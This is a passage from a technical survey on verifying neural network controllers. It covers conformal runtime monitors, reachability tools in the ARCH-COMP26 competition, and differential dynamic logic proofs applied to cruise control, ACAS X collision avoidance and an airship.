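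1. Collect calibration runs that played no part in training the network.
2. Give each a score, the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness.
3. For K runs and a failure rate δ, let C be the p-th smallest score, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. In a new run, subtract C from the predicted robustness. The actual robustness is at least this large with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 99 calibration runs and a target of 95%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. If C is 0.3 and the predicted robustness is 0.5, the bound is 0.2, and the monitor clears the run.

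The proof assumes only that the 99 old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, and a poor network only makes C larger. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) ensures exchangeability by drawing each run's starting state and disturbances independently. A hundred successive moments of one drive are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before.

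Lindemann and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude. With 5,680 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the bound was correct in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, with 200 calibration runs. Depending on the controller and the requirement, the bound was correct in 92 to 98 of 100 runs.

The paper also proposes a version that bounds the prediction error at every future time step, so that an engineer can see which part of a requirement is at risk. This version needs far more data because it divides the allowed failure rate among the time steps. For the F-16, dividing 5% among 200 time steps leaves 0.025% for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The driving example had 200 runs, which was too few for this version.

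### What marginal coverage leaves open

The 95% guarantee is marginal, meaning it is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. An engineer usually calibrates only once, and an unlucky set of runs lowers the coverage. About one in twenty sets of 99 calibration runs gives true coverage below 91%.

The average also hides differences between conditions. If a tenth of all drives are in the rain, a monitor could be right in 99% of dry drives and only 59% of wet ones, and still reach 95% overall.

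The guarantee also does not apply separately to the runs that the monitor clears. The bound may be wrong in 5% of all runs, so if the monitor clears only a tenth of all runs, half of those cleared could violate the requirement without exceeding that limit. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, but their theorem is easy to misread as a guarantee about each cleared run.

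### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the system operates under different conditions from the calibration runs. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, using a simplified F-16 example with a learned predictor. They added random noise to the altitude of one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, the ordinary method fell short of the 80% target, while a corrected version reached it.

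The correction assumes a limit on the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. The limit in this experiment was 0.142, so an event with a probability of 0.942 in calibration has a probability of at least 0.8 in the test. The corrected method therefore uses a target of about 94.2% instead of 80% and takes the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st.

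If the distance can be as large as the permitted failure rate, no finite bound exists. A target of 95% therefore requires a distance below 0.05. The engineer also has to know an upper limit on the distance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from test runs to validate the method, but an engineer with enough runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly.

In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead give the calibration runs different weights. If rainy drives are three times as common in operation as in the calibration data, each rainy drive in that data counts three times as much. The guarantee depends on how well the engineer estimates these ratios.

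Updating the controller can itself cause the shift, because the new controller leads the system into different states. An error bound from the old controller's runs then no longer applies. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) restore the guarantee by limiting how much each update can increase the error.

A high success rate in a test can also make a guarantee seem broader than it is. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a neural network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 and added a conformal filter that can replace the network's commands. In the hardest test, with a different aerodynamic model, stronger noise and a sudden change of target speed, the network met the requirement in 60% of runs without the filter and 95%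 with it.

The experiment does not support Beirami and Islam's description of this as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. They calibrated the filter under normal conditions, with a target of only 70% for each one-step prediction. The 95% comes from 19 successes in 20 test runs, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least about 78%. The requirement also became stricter as the disturbances grew, so the results do not isolate the effect of the shift.

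### Confidence and proof

A 95% confidence statement describes how reliable the testing method is. If many teams test systems this way, at most about 5% of them will make a false claim, but no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. More runs can reduce the error rate but can't bring it to zero, whereas a correct proof about a model has no error rate.

For the noisy system in the previous section, a certificate bounded the probability of failure within 100 steps by 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ under normal noise. No feasible number of sampled runs could support a bound close to this. Proofs can also cover unlimited time and every choice an adversary could make, which a finite sample cannot.

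But with the rare large pushes from the same example, about 8% of runs fail. The proof is still correct for normal noise but useless for this system. In contrast, 100 runs of the real system would include at least one failure with probability above 99.9%. Sampling is therefore the stronger evidence when the equations are missing or doubtful, the required failure rate is not too small, and the runs come from the real system. If the runs come from a simulator, the confidence statement applies only to the simulator, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other model.

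Even when the runs come from the real system, the guarantee covers only the distribution the engineer sampled. If 2,995 summer drives all succeed, they support the claim that the failure rate in summer is below 0.001, but they don't bound the failure rate on ice.

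## How is a neural network controller checked together with the system it steers?

Testing a controller on sampled simulation runs can miss starting states from which it fails. If an engineer knows the physical system's equations and the weights of its neural network controller, reachability analysis can cover every run from a set of starting states. It computes a set that is guaranteed to contain all the states the system can reach. The system is safe if that set contains no unsafe state.

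Most digital controllers work in fixed periods. At the start of each period, sensors measure the state and the network computes a control input, which the actuators hold until the next period begins. The verifier follows the same cycle with sets instead of single states:

1. Take a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the network's output over this set.
3. Enclose all solutions of the differential equation that start in the set and use an input within these bounds, at every moment of the period.
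4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

If the enclosure overlaps an unsafe region, a real run may not enter that region, because the enclosure can also contain states that the system never reaches. The tool then has to tighten the enclosure or find a run that fails. Loose enclosures also make it harder to prove that the system reaches a goal, because the whole enclosure must fit inside the goal.

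### Why enclosures grow

Interval arithmetic, the range method from the first section, does not track how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, as if the two terms could take different values. A method that tracks the fact that the terms are equal gives 0.

In a closed loop, this error feeds into the next period. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and its controller sets the sideways velocity u for half a second at a time. The network computes u = max{0, −x} − max{0, x}, which equals −x, so each period halves the distance. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre after ten periods.

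Interval arithmetic puts each hidden unit between 0 and 1, and therefore u between −1 and 1, which happens to be its exact range. But the new position is x + 0.5u, and the method puts it between −1.5 and 1.5, because it includes the case where a car at the right edge steers further right. After ten periods, the enclosure extends 58 metres to either side. Tighter bounds on u would not help, because the verifier no longer tracks how u depends on x.

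Enclosures also grow when their shape does not closely fit the set after it moves, which is called the wrapping effect. If a system rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has sides √2 times as long. After eight such rotations the square is back where it started, but a verifier that draws a new upright box around the rotated previous box each time ends up with sides 16 times as long as the square's.

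### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the link to the input by bounding each unit between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and r > 0, the upper line passes through the ReLU's values at both ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l).

For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation.

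The method CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works backwards from the output and replaces each unit by one of its lines. An upper bound on the output uses the upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. The small network from the first section, y = h₁ − 2h₂ with h₁ = max{0, x} and h₂ = max{0, x − 1}, shows how much this helps. For x between 0 and 2, intervals could prove only that y lies between −2 and 2. Linear bounds use h₁ = x, which is exact here, and h₂ ≥ α(x − 1), so

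y ≤ x − 2α(x − 1).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right side has a maximum of 2. With α = 1/2, it is x − (x − 1) = 1 for every x, which proves the property that could not be proved with intervals. The upper line h₂ ≤ x/2 gives y ≥ 0, so both bounds are exact. The extension α-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

CROWN bounds each layer's units by working backwards from that layer, so a network with L layers of n units takes roughly L²n³/2 multiplications, or about 100,000 for five layers of 20 units. Optimising α repeats the calculation many times, but graphics cards do this kind of arithmetic quickly.

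### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set by shared factors, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The car's starting position is x = ε₁. The ReLU's graph lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the verifier writes max{0, x} = x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4, where ε₂ stands for the unknown position between the lines. The other hidden unit gets its own factor ε₃ in the same way. Subtracting the two gives u = −x + (ε₃ − ε₂)/4, and the new position is

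x + 0.5u = x/2 + (ε₃ − ε₂)/8.

This lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The enclosure now shrinks by a quarter in each period instead of growing by half. A rotation causes no wrapping because a zonotope represents the result of any linear map exactly.

| Method | Enclosure after one period | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 m | ±58 m |
| Zonotopes | ±0.75 m | ±0.056 m |
| Zonotopes, starting set split at 0 | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |
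| True range | ±0.5 m | ±0.001 m |

However, the list of factors keeps growing. A controller with 100 hidden units can add 100 factors per period, or 5,000 over 50 periods. Tools therefore merge the smaller factors from time to time, which loses some of the links again.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (x, x²) for x between −1 and 1 are exactly (ε₁, ε₁²). Enclosing this curve in an ordinary zonotope requires an independent factor, as in (ε₁, ½ + ½ε₂), which fills a rectangle. Many operations on polynomial zonotopes still take polynomial time, but products quickly create new terms, which the tool also has to merge.

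### Taylor models and splitting

The solutions of the differential equation also need an enclosure. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. For x′ = −x, with a starting value x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1 and a period of 0.1 seconds, the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2) is within 0.0002 of the solution throughout the period. Because the polynomial contains x₀, it preserves the solution's dependence on the starting state. To prove the error bound, the tool chooses a candidate interval and substitutes every function within that margin of the polynomial into the right-hand side of the differential equation. If integrating the results always gives functions within the same margin, the interval is a valid error bound.

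A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms. For a drone with 12 state variables, the polynomial for each variable has up to 13 terms at degree 1, 455 at degree 3 and 6,188 at degree 5. Tools therefore often use a high degree in time and a low one in the starting state.

A tool can also split the starting set into boxes and analyse each one separately. In the lane example, a car that starts between 0 and 1 stays on that side of 0, so neither ReLU's input changes sign and the zonotope calculation is exact. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, as with the cells of an interval MDP, but many processors can share the work because the boxes are independent.

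### The 2026 competition

The ARCH competition has a category for neural network controllers. According to its *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools took part in 2026, and the organisers ran all of them on the same server. The twelve benchmarks contain 23 tasks, because some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions.

| Tool | Encloses the network with | Encloses the physical system with | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
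|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | 14, one on a smaller starting set | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When CORA and JuliaReach find a run that violates the specification, they recompute it with sets, because rounding errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a false counterexample. Their results support the violations that CROWN-Reach found by simulation on the airplane and double pendulum models.

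Three of the benchmarks show the typical scale:

| Benchmark | Controller | Starting set | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 units | Lead car within a 20 m range, following car within 1 m, each speed within 0.2 m/s | 5 s, 50 periods |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | 1 hidden layer of 500 units | Each coordinate within a range of 0.05, heading and speed within 0.01 | 10 s, 50 periods |
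| VerticalCAS, aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks with 5 hidden layers of 20 units | Relative altitude within a 4 ft range, one of four descent rates | 10 s, 10 periods |

In the adaptive cruise control example, the lead car brakes suddenly, and the following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. At the start, the required gap is about 52 metres and the actual gap is between 79 and 100 metres. All four tools verified that the car keeps the required gap, immrax in 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach in 0.5, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and CORA in 3.2. immrax is fast partly because it turns the reachability problem into a single simulation of a larger system, whose variables describe the enclosure of the reachable states.

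In the unicycle problem, a vehicle has to reach a small target within ten seconds while a slight disturbance acts on its speed. JuliaReach took 7 seconds to verify this, CORA took 8 and CROWN-Reach took 10.5. The vehicle arrives only at the last moment, so the enclosure has to be very tight at the end. JuliaReach split the starting set into 21 boxes and evaluated its Taylor models at exactly ten seconds. It also treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

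In VerticalCAS, a network advises the pilot once a second to climb, descend or do nothing, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above or below an intruder. The pilot can follow the advice with up to three different accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked two fixed strategies. If the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, the aircraft is safe at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and unsafe at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, then of these four rates, only 19.5 is safe. JuliaReach checked only the middle strategy and got the same results. Every result took less than half a second to compute.

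The pilot's choice of acceleration matters when the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second. Suppose it starts 129 feet above the intruder and the networks' advisory is to stop descending from the first second. The pilot may then accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. At 9.39, the separation in feet after t seconds is 129 − 22.5t + 4.70t², which never falls below 102 feet. At 8.05, the separation is 97.7 feet after three seconds.

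The original requirement must hold for every sequence of pilot choices. The unsafe runs use permitted accelerations, so they refute it for three of the four descent rates. The requirement remains unproved for the descent rate of 19.5, because a pilot could combine the options in up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways over ten seconds. Choosing the option that gives the closest approach each second may not produce the worst sequence, because the aircraft's position also affects later advice.

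### Harder benchmarks

In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The benchmark includes two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. For networks of this size, how a controller is trained can therefore matter more than how many units it has.

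The quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, has to settle at a given altitude within five seconds. CORA verified this requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the problem into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could verify it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six directions.

No tool completely solved the CartPole or spacecraft docking benchmarks. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, requires 500 control periods in ten seconds, and CORA verified it only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each direction. In spacecraft docking, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft, so the requirement is nonlinear. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities.

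The results for immrax are hard to compare with the others because it models the network as reacting continuously instead of once per period. The other three tools verified the single pendulum, but immrax did not, because with continuous feedback a run from one corner of the starting set reaches the safe range too late. A controller verified under one timing model may therefore fail under another. The immrax result for the attitude control benchmark, a rotating rigid body, is unclear because the results table lists it as falsified while the accompanying text describes the benchmark as verified.

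The 2025 edition used the same benchmarks and hardware but had a fifth tool, NNV. According to the category's 2025 report, NNV verified nine tasks and falsified six, all of which CORA and CROWN-Reach also settled. NNV was slower, taking 27 seconds for adaptive cruise control. No results were therefore lost when NNV was absent in 2026, and the verdicts of the other four tools hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach verified one double pendulum controller in 14 minutes instead of 40, and one controller for a cart on a spring in 66 seconds instead of 232.

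### Why networks without a loop can be larger

Open-loop verification checks a network alone, for instance whether a small change to an image can change its classification. VNN-COMP is the annual competition for this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The largest network classifies images and takes about 150,000 input values. The controllers in the ARCH category are much smaller, and none has more than a thousand units or more than twelve inputs. The docking controller, one of the larger ones, has about 68,000 parameters, 2,000 times fewer than the image classifier.

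The tools cannot always prove the properties that the organisers set, so the size of a benchmark network does not show how large a network the tools can verify. Difficulty also depends on the property being checked. Some properties of the 138-million-parameter network allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of its units with a fixed sign. Other benchmarks in the same competition use much smaller networks. One uses two vision transformers that were kept shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify.

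The gap is unlikely to come from the methods for bounding networks, because tools in both competitions use the same ones. CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. CORA entered both competitions in 2025 and came fourth in VNN-COMP.

An open-loop verifier bounds the network's output once, and a loose bound is good enough if it stays on the right side of a threshold. In a closed loop, the extra width from one period carries into the next period's starting set, so it compounds. If each period makes the enclosure 5% wider than it should be, the enclosure is 11 times too wide after 50 periods and about 40 billion times too wide after 500, as in CartPole. Enclosing the solutions of the differential equation adds further error.

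Open-loop tools can also split the problem into cases based on the network's units. When the sign of a ReLU's input z is uncertain, α,β-CROWN considers z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, and the ReLU is linear in each case. Good bounds rule out many of these cases early. In a closed loop, each remaining case would also have to go through the differential equation and then through the network again. This fits the earlier theoretical result that applying a network repeatedly makes verification much harder.

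### Short times and small starting sets

The competition's proofs cover only the benchmarks' time limits, which range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car is still moving at about 23 metres per second at the five-second limit, so the proof does not establish whether the following car keeps its distance until both have stopped. Reachability can cover unlimited time if the enclosure returns inside the starting set, which makes that set an invariant at the start of each period. This happens in the lane example, where ±0.75 lies within ±1. None of the twelve benchmarks requires a proof for unlimited time.

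GoTube, which entered in 2024, is meant to address both limits statistically. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that it builds a tube around all runs from a ball of starting states by solving an optimisation problem at each time step. Its developers state that errors do not accumulate from step to step, so the tool can handle larger starting sets and much longer times. But the tube contains all runs only with a chosen level of confidence, so the result is closer to the sampling guarantees of the previous section than to a proof. GoTube did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

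Splitting the starting set into boxes extends a proof to larger sets only while the number of boxes stays manageable. Covering the quadrotor's full starting set with boxes of the size JuliaReach can verify would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes. At ten seconds each, verifying them one after another would take about 300,000 years. CORA verified the same set in 33 seconds, which shows that a tighter enclosure can help far more than splitting.

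Another approach is to train controllers that are easier to verify, as in the navigation benchmark. This helps only if the designer can still change the controller.

The competition results also depend on expert tuning. CORA's developers adjusted its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5. Participants had worked with the same twelve benchmarks since 2024, whereas VNN-COMP participants had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final tests. An engineer with a new system would first have to find suitable settings, and the published running times do not include the time this takes.

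## Can a safety proof about a physical system be carried over to a neural network?

Reachability tools verify a neural network together with the system it steers, but their proofs in the 2026 competition covered at most 40 seconds. Proofs in differential dynamic logic (dL) cover unlimited time, but they usually concern a control envelope, which describes the actions proved safe in each state. Applying dL's rules directly to a network with hundreds of units is impractical. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connect dL to network verification with a method called VerSAILLE. They first prove an envelope safe in dL, and a network verifier then checks that the network always chooses an action inside it. The verifier does not have to enclose the solutions of a differential equation, because the dL proof already covers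 the physics.

### From the envelope to the network

The braking car from the dL section is a simple enough example to work through in full. Its distance from the stoplight is d metres and its speed is v metres per second. The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, accelerates at 2, and makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds.

The first step is the dL proof, which the earlier section completed. The envelope lets the car brake at any time and accelerate if

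χ: d ≥ 0.1v² + 0.14v + 0.014.

The invariant is J: d ≥ 0.1v², which means that the car can still stop in time.

The second step turns the envelope into a formula about single decisions. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, does this with dL's own rules. It writes a⁺ for the acceleration the controller has just chosen and works out when the envelope has a run that ends with a = a⁺. The braking branch has one if a⁺ = −5, and the accelerating branch has one if a⁺ = 2 and χ is true. The envelope may take either branch, so the result is

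a⁺ = −5, or (a⁺ = 2 and χ).

The full formula also requires that the controller leaves d and v unchanged and resets the clock.

In the third step, the verifier searches for a state in which J is true but the network's choice violates this formula. Suppose the network computes

y = d − 1.64v − 3·max{0, v − 15} − 0.014

for speeds from 0 to 30, and the car accelerates if y ≥ 0 and brakes otherwise. Braking is always permitted, so a violation would need y ≥ 0 and χ false. There is no such state. The distance at which the network starts to accelerate follows two straight lines that meet the curve in χ at speeds of 0, 15 and 30 and lie above it in between. The network is more cautious than the envelope requires. At 20 metres per second, it accelerates only if the light is at least 47.8 metres away, while the envelope requires 42.8.

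The last step proves, by induction on the number of rounds, that the car with this network never passes the light. J is true at the start of the first round. If J is true at the start of any round, the third step shows that the envelope permits the network's action. The car then moves under the same differential equation as in the dL proof, so that proof already covers this round. The car therefore stays short of the light throughout the round, and J is true again at the end.

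To make this argument precise, Teuber and colleagues express the network as a dL program, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. The program sets a⁺ to an arbitrary value and continues only if that value equals the network's output. At least one run always passes this test, because the network has an output for every input, so the test can't make a safety claim trivially true by excluding every run. Such a mirror exists for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

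The verifier can also find a fault. If the weight 3 in the network were 2, the car would accelerate when it was travelling at 25 metres per second and was 64 metres from the light. At that point it could still stop within 62.5 metres, so J is true, but χ requires 66 metres. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, the car is 61.5 metres from the light and needs 63.5 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it passes the light at about 4.5 metres per second.

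A network is usually reliable only in the range of inputs it was trained on, so VerSAILLE lets the user restrict the model to that range and discard every run that leaves it. At 40 metres per second, even the correct network would accelerate 162 metres from the light, but the envelope requires a distance of 165.6 metres. The network's safety proof therefore applies to a real car only if something else, such as a speed limiter, keeps the car at or below 30 metres per second.

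### How Mosaic handles the polynomials

Most network verifiers accept only linear inequalities, arranged as input conditions followed by a list of forbidden outputs. The formulas from VerSAILLE contain terms such as v² and may nest "and" and "or" many levels deep. Mosaic translates these formulas into queries that these verifiers can handle.

The verifier first bounds each polynomial by straight lines. For example, it can crudely bound the curve in χ by the single line 3.14v + 0.014, which meets the curve at speeds of 0 and 30 metres per second. With this line, it reports a possible fault at 15 metres per second and 30 metres from the light. The correct network accelerates there. The line requires 47.1 metres but χ requires only 24.6, so the counterexample is spurious.

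Mosaic removes spurious counterexamples by going back to the exact polynomial. In the region around any counterexample where the pattern of active units stays the same, a ReLU network is affine. For speeds up to 15, the example network is y = d − 1.64v − 0.014. A real fault in this region would need

1.64v + 0.014 ≤ d < 0.1v² + 0.14v + 0.014.

This requires 1.5v < 0.1v², so v would have to be above 15, which is outside the region. Mosaic can therefore discard the whole region at once. For the faulty network, the same calculation in the region above 15 leaves real faults at speeds above 20.

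The only variables in the exact check are the network's inputs, two in this case, even if the network has hundreds of units. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks on a bounded range of inputs.

Mosaic also reduces the number of queries. It divides the input space into tiles according to which input conditions are true and collects all the forbidden outputs for each tile, so the verifier has to push each tile through the network only once. In one case from the collision-avoidance study below, the formula had 110 distinct conditions, and naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations. Discarding combinations with contradictory conditions, such as v > 20 and v < 10, left about 66,700, and grouping these by tile reduced the number of queries to about 19,000.

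### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues first tested their tool, N³V, on a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. They trained a network with four layers of 64 ReLUs to control the following car, and N³V took 87 seconds to show that the network was unsafe. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. They then trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where N³V had found faults. After two rounds of this, the network was safe except in a small region where the gap between the cars was below 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100. They suggest an emergency brake for this region.

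N³V verified the rest in 124 seconds. General-purpose solvers failed on the same formula. Mathematica ran out of memory; dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT were still running after 12 hours; and two versions of Z3 returned "unknown".

Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop reachability tools on 0.009% of the states. Only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. The comparison probably understates what such tools can do, because it used tools from the 2022 competition and they chose the settings, which greatly affect the tools' results.

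A second experiment shows a more basic difficulty. In principle, a closed-loop tool could also prove safety for unlimited time by showing that one round starting in J never leaves J. But the edge of J is curved and NNV's sets have flat sides, so they cannot match J exactly. A slightly larger set contains states from which even full braking fails, so the proof cannot succeed. A smaller set leaves out states near the edge, where mistakes are most likely. With one such set, NNV "verified" the original controller over a range of gaps, despite the controller's known faults.

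### Airborne collision avoidance

ACAS X is a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to advise pilots when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. (Teuber and colleagues print "or" instead of "and", which would include distant aircraft at the same altitude.)

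Jeannin and co-authors proved a control envelope for this problem in dL and found unsafe advice in the original ACAS X proposal. In their envelope, each advisory specifies a range of vertical speeds and a minimum acceleration for reaching it. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" requires an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. A pilot in level flight who accelerates at that minimum reaches 1,500 feet per minute after 3.1 seconds, and gains 86 feet in five seconds and 111 feet in six. If the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the advisory is therefore early enough when issued six seconds before the encounter, but too late at five.

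Teuber and colleagues used this envelope to check networks that Julian and colleagues had trained to give the advice. There is a separate network for each previous advisory. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units, 270 ReLUs in total, and chooses among nine advisories. The analysis covered every relative altitude up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the encounter. The VerticalCAS benchmark in the previous section used smaller networks and a far narrower range of altitudes. For intruders in level flight, the results were:

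| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Time to first counterexample | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 2 minutes | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 5 minutes | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 58 minutes | 5,360 |
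| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 22 minutes | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 83 minutes | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 32 minutes | 7,846 |

The regions differ in size, so their number does not measure how much of the input space is unsafe. In one counterexample, the pilot is already following an advisory to climb when the network advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute instead. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, which better advice would have prevented. The "do not climb" network passed only with Mosaic's exact check, because the linear bounds alone produced spurious counterexamples.

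The two safe results don't show that the network warns the pilot in time, because Teuber and colleagues, like Jeannin and co-authors, exclude the ninth advisory, "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would pass.

Each safe result also covers only the advice of one network. If the "do not climb" network advises a climb, the network for that advisory takes over at the next decision, and that network is one of the six with faults. So the results don't prove that a whole encounter is safe, even if it begins with one of the two safe networks. They also depend on the intruder flying level. Teuber and colleagues searched part of the input space with climbing and descending intruders and found counterexamples for both networks. These counterexamples assume that the advised vertical speeds are relative to the intruder, which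 is one of two possible readings.

### An airship that never crashed in testing

The airship study shows that a neural network can perform well in tests and still be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it completed an evaluation of 30,000 time steps without crashing. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. In 4.1 hours, it covered all the regions that might be unsafe and confirmed 72 of them with concrete counterexamples. The exact check was limited to four seconds per region, so some of the unconfirmed regions may be safe.

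The test and the proof are consistent because the simulator drew the turbulence at random, whereas the envelope requires safety for every possible sequence of gusts. The network fails only under sequences that random wind almost never produces. An operator who trusted the wind model might accept this risk. But the proof shows that the network had not learned to avoid obstacles in all the conditions it was supposed to handle, which 30,000 steps without a crash had not revealed.

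An envelope may forbid some safe actions as well as dangerous ones. The cruise-control and collision-avoidance studies therefore also simulated faults to confirm that the faults led to collisions.

### Correcting the network while it runs

An engineer can also use the ModelPlex formula to override an unsafe network's actions during operation. Before each action takes effect, a monitor inserts the current numbers into the formula. If the faulty network from the first example outputs a command to accelerate when the speed is 25 metres per second and 64 metres are left, the monitor brakes instead, because χ requires 66 metres. The check takes only a few multiplications, however large the network is.

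*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares proving a network safe in advance with two methods that check its actions as it runs. VeriPhy replaces every forbidden action with a fixed fallback, such as braking. It also generates the monitor's code, together with a proof that the code handles machine arithmetic correctly. Justified Speculative Control, by Fulton and Platzer, uses the probabilities that many networks give for each action, and chooses the most probable action that the monitor's formula permits.

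Suppose the stoplight car can also hold its speed, and the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1. When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 42.5 metres from the light, it may not accelerate, because that requires 42.8 metres, but it may hold its speed, which requires 42 metres. VeriPhy would brake, while Justified Speculative Control would hold the speed.

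Justified Speculative Control can also restrict a network's actions during training. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, warns that a shield can interfere with learning. If the shield always brakes in time, a car may learn to accelerate at full power and rely on the shield to brake. Such a car would be safe in the model but uncomfortable, and dangerous if anyone removed the shield.

The original version of Justified Speculative Control enforces the formula only while the surroundings behave as the dL model predicts. When they do not, the safety proof no longer applies. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. They relaxed the rule to check only whether the current state satisfies the invariant.

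Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's default "brake" command did not match its written specification. The command lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. They therefore trained new networks that accelerate, hold speed or brake directly. Neither of the two networks they analysed was safe. The analysis of the first took 3.6 hours and found unsafe behaviour that included 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic.

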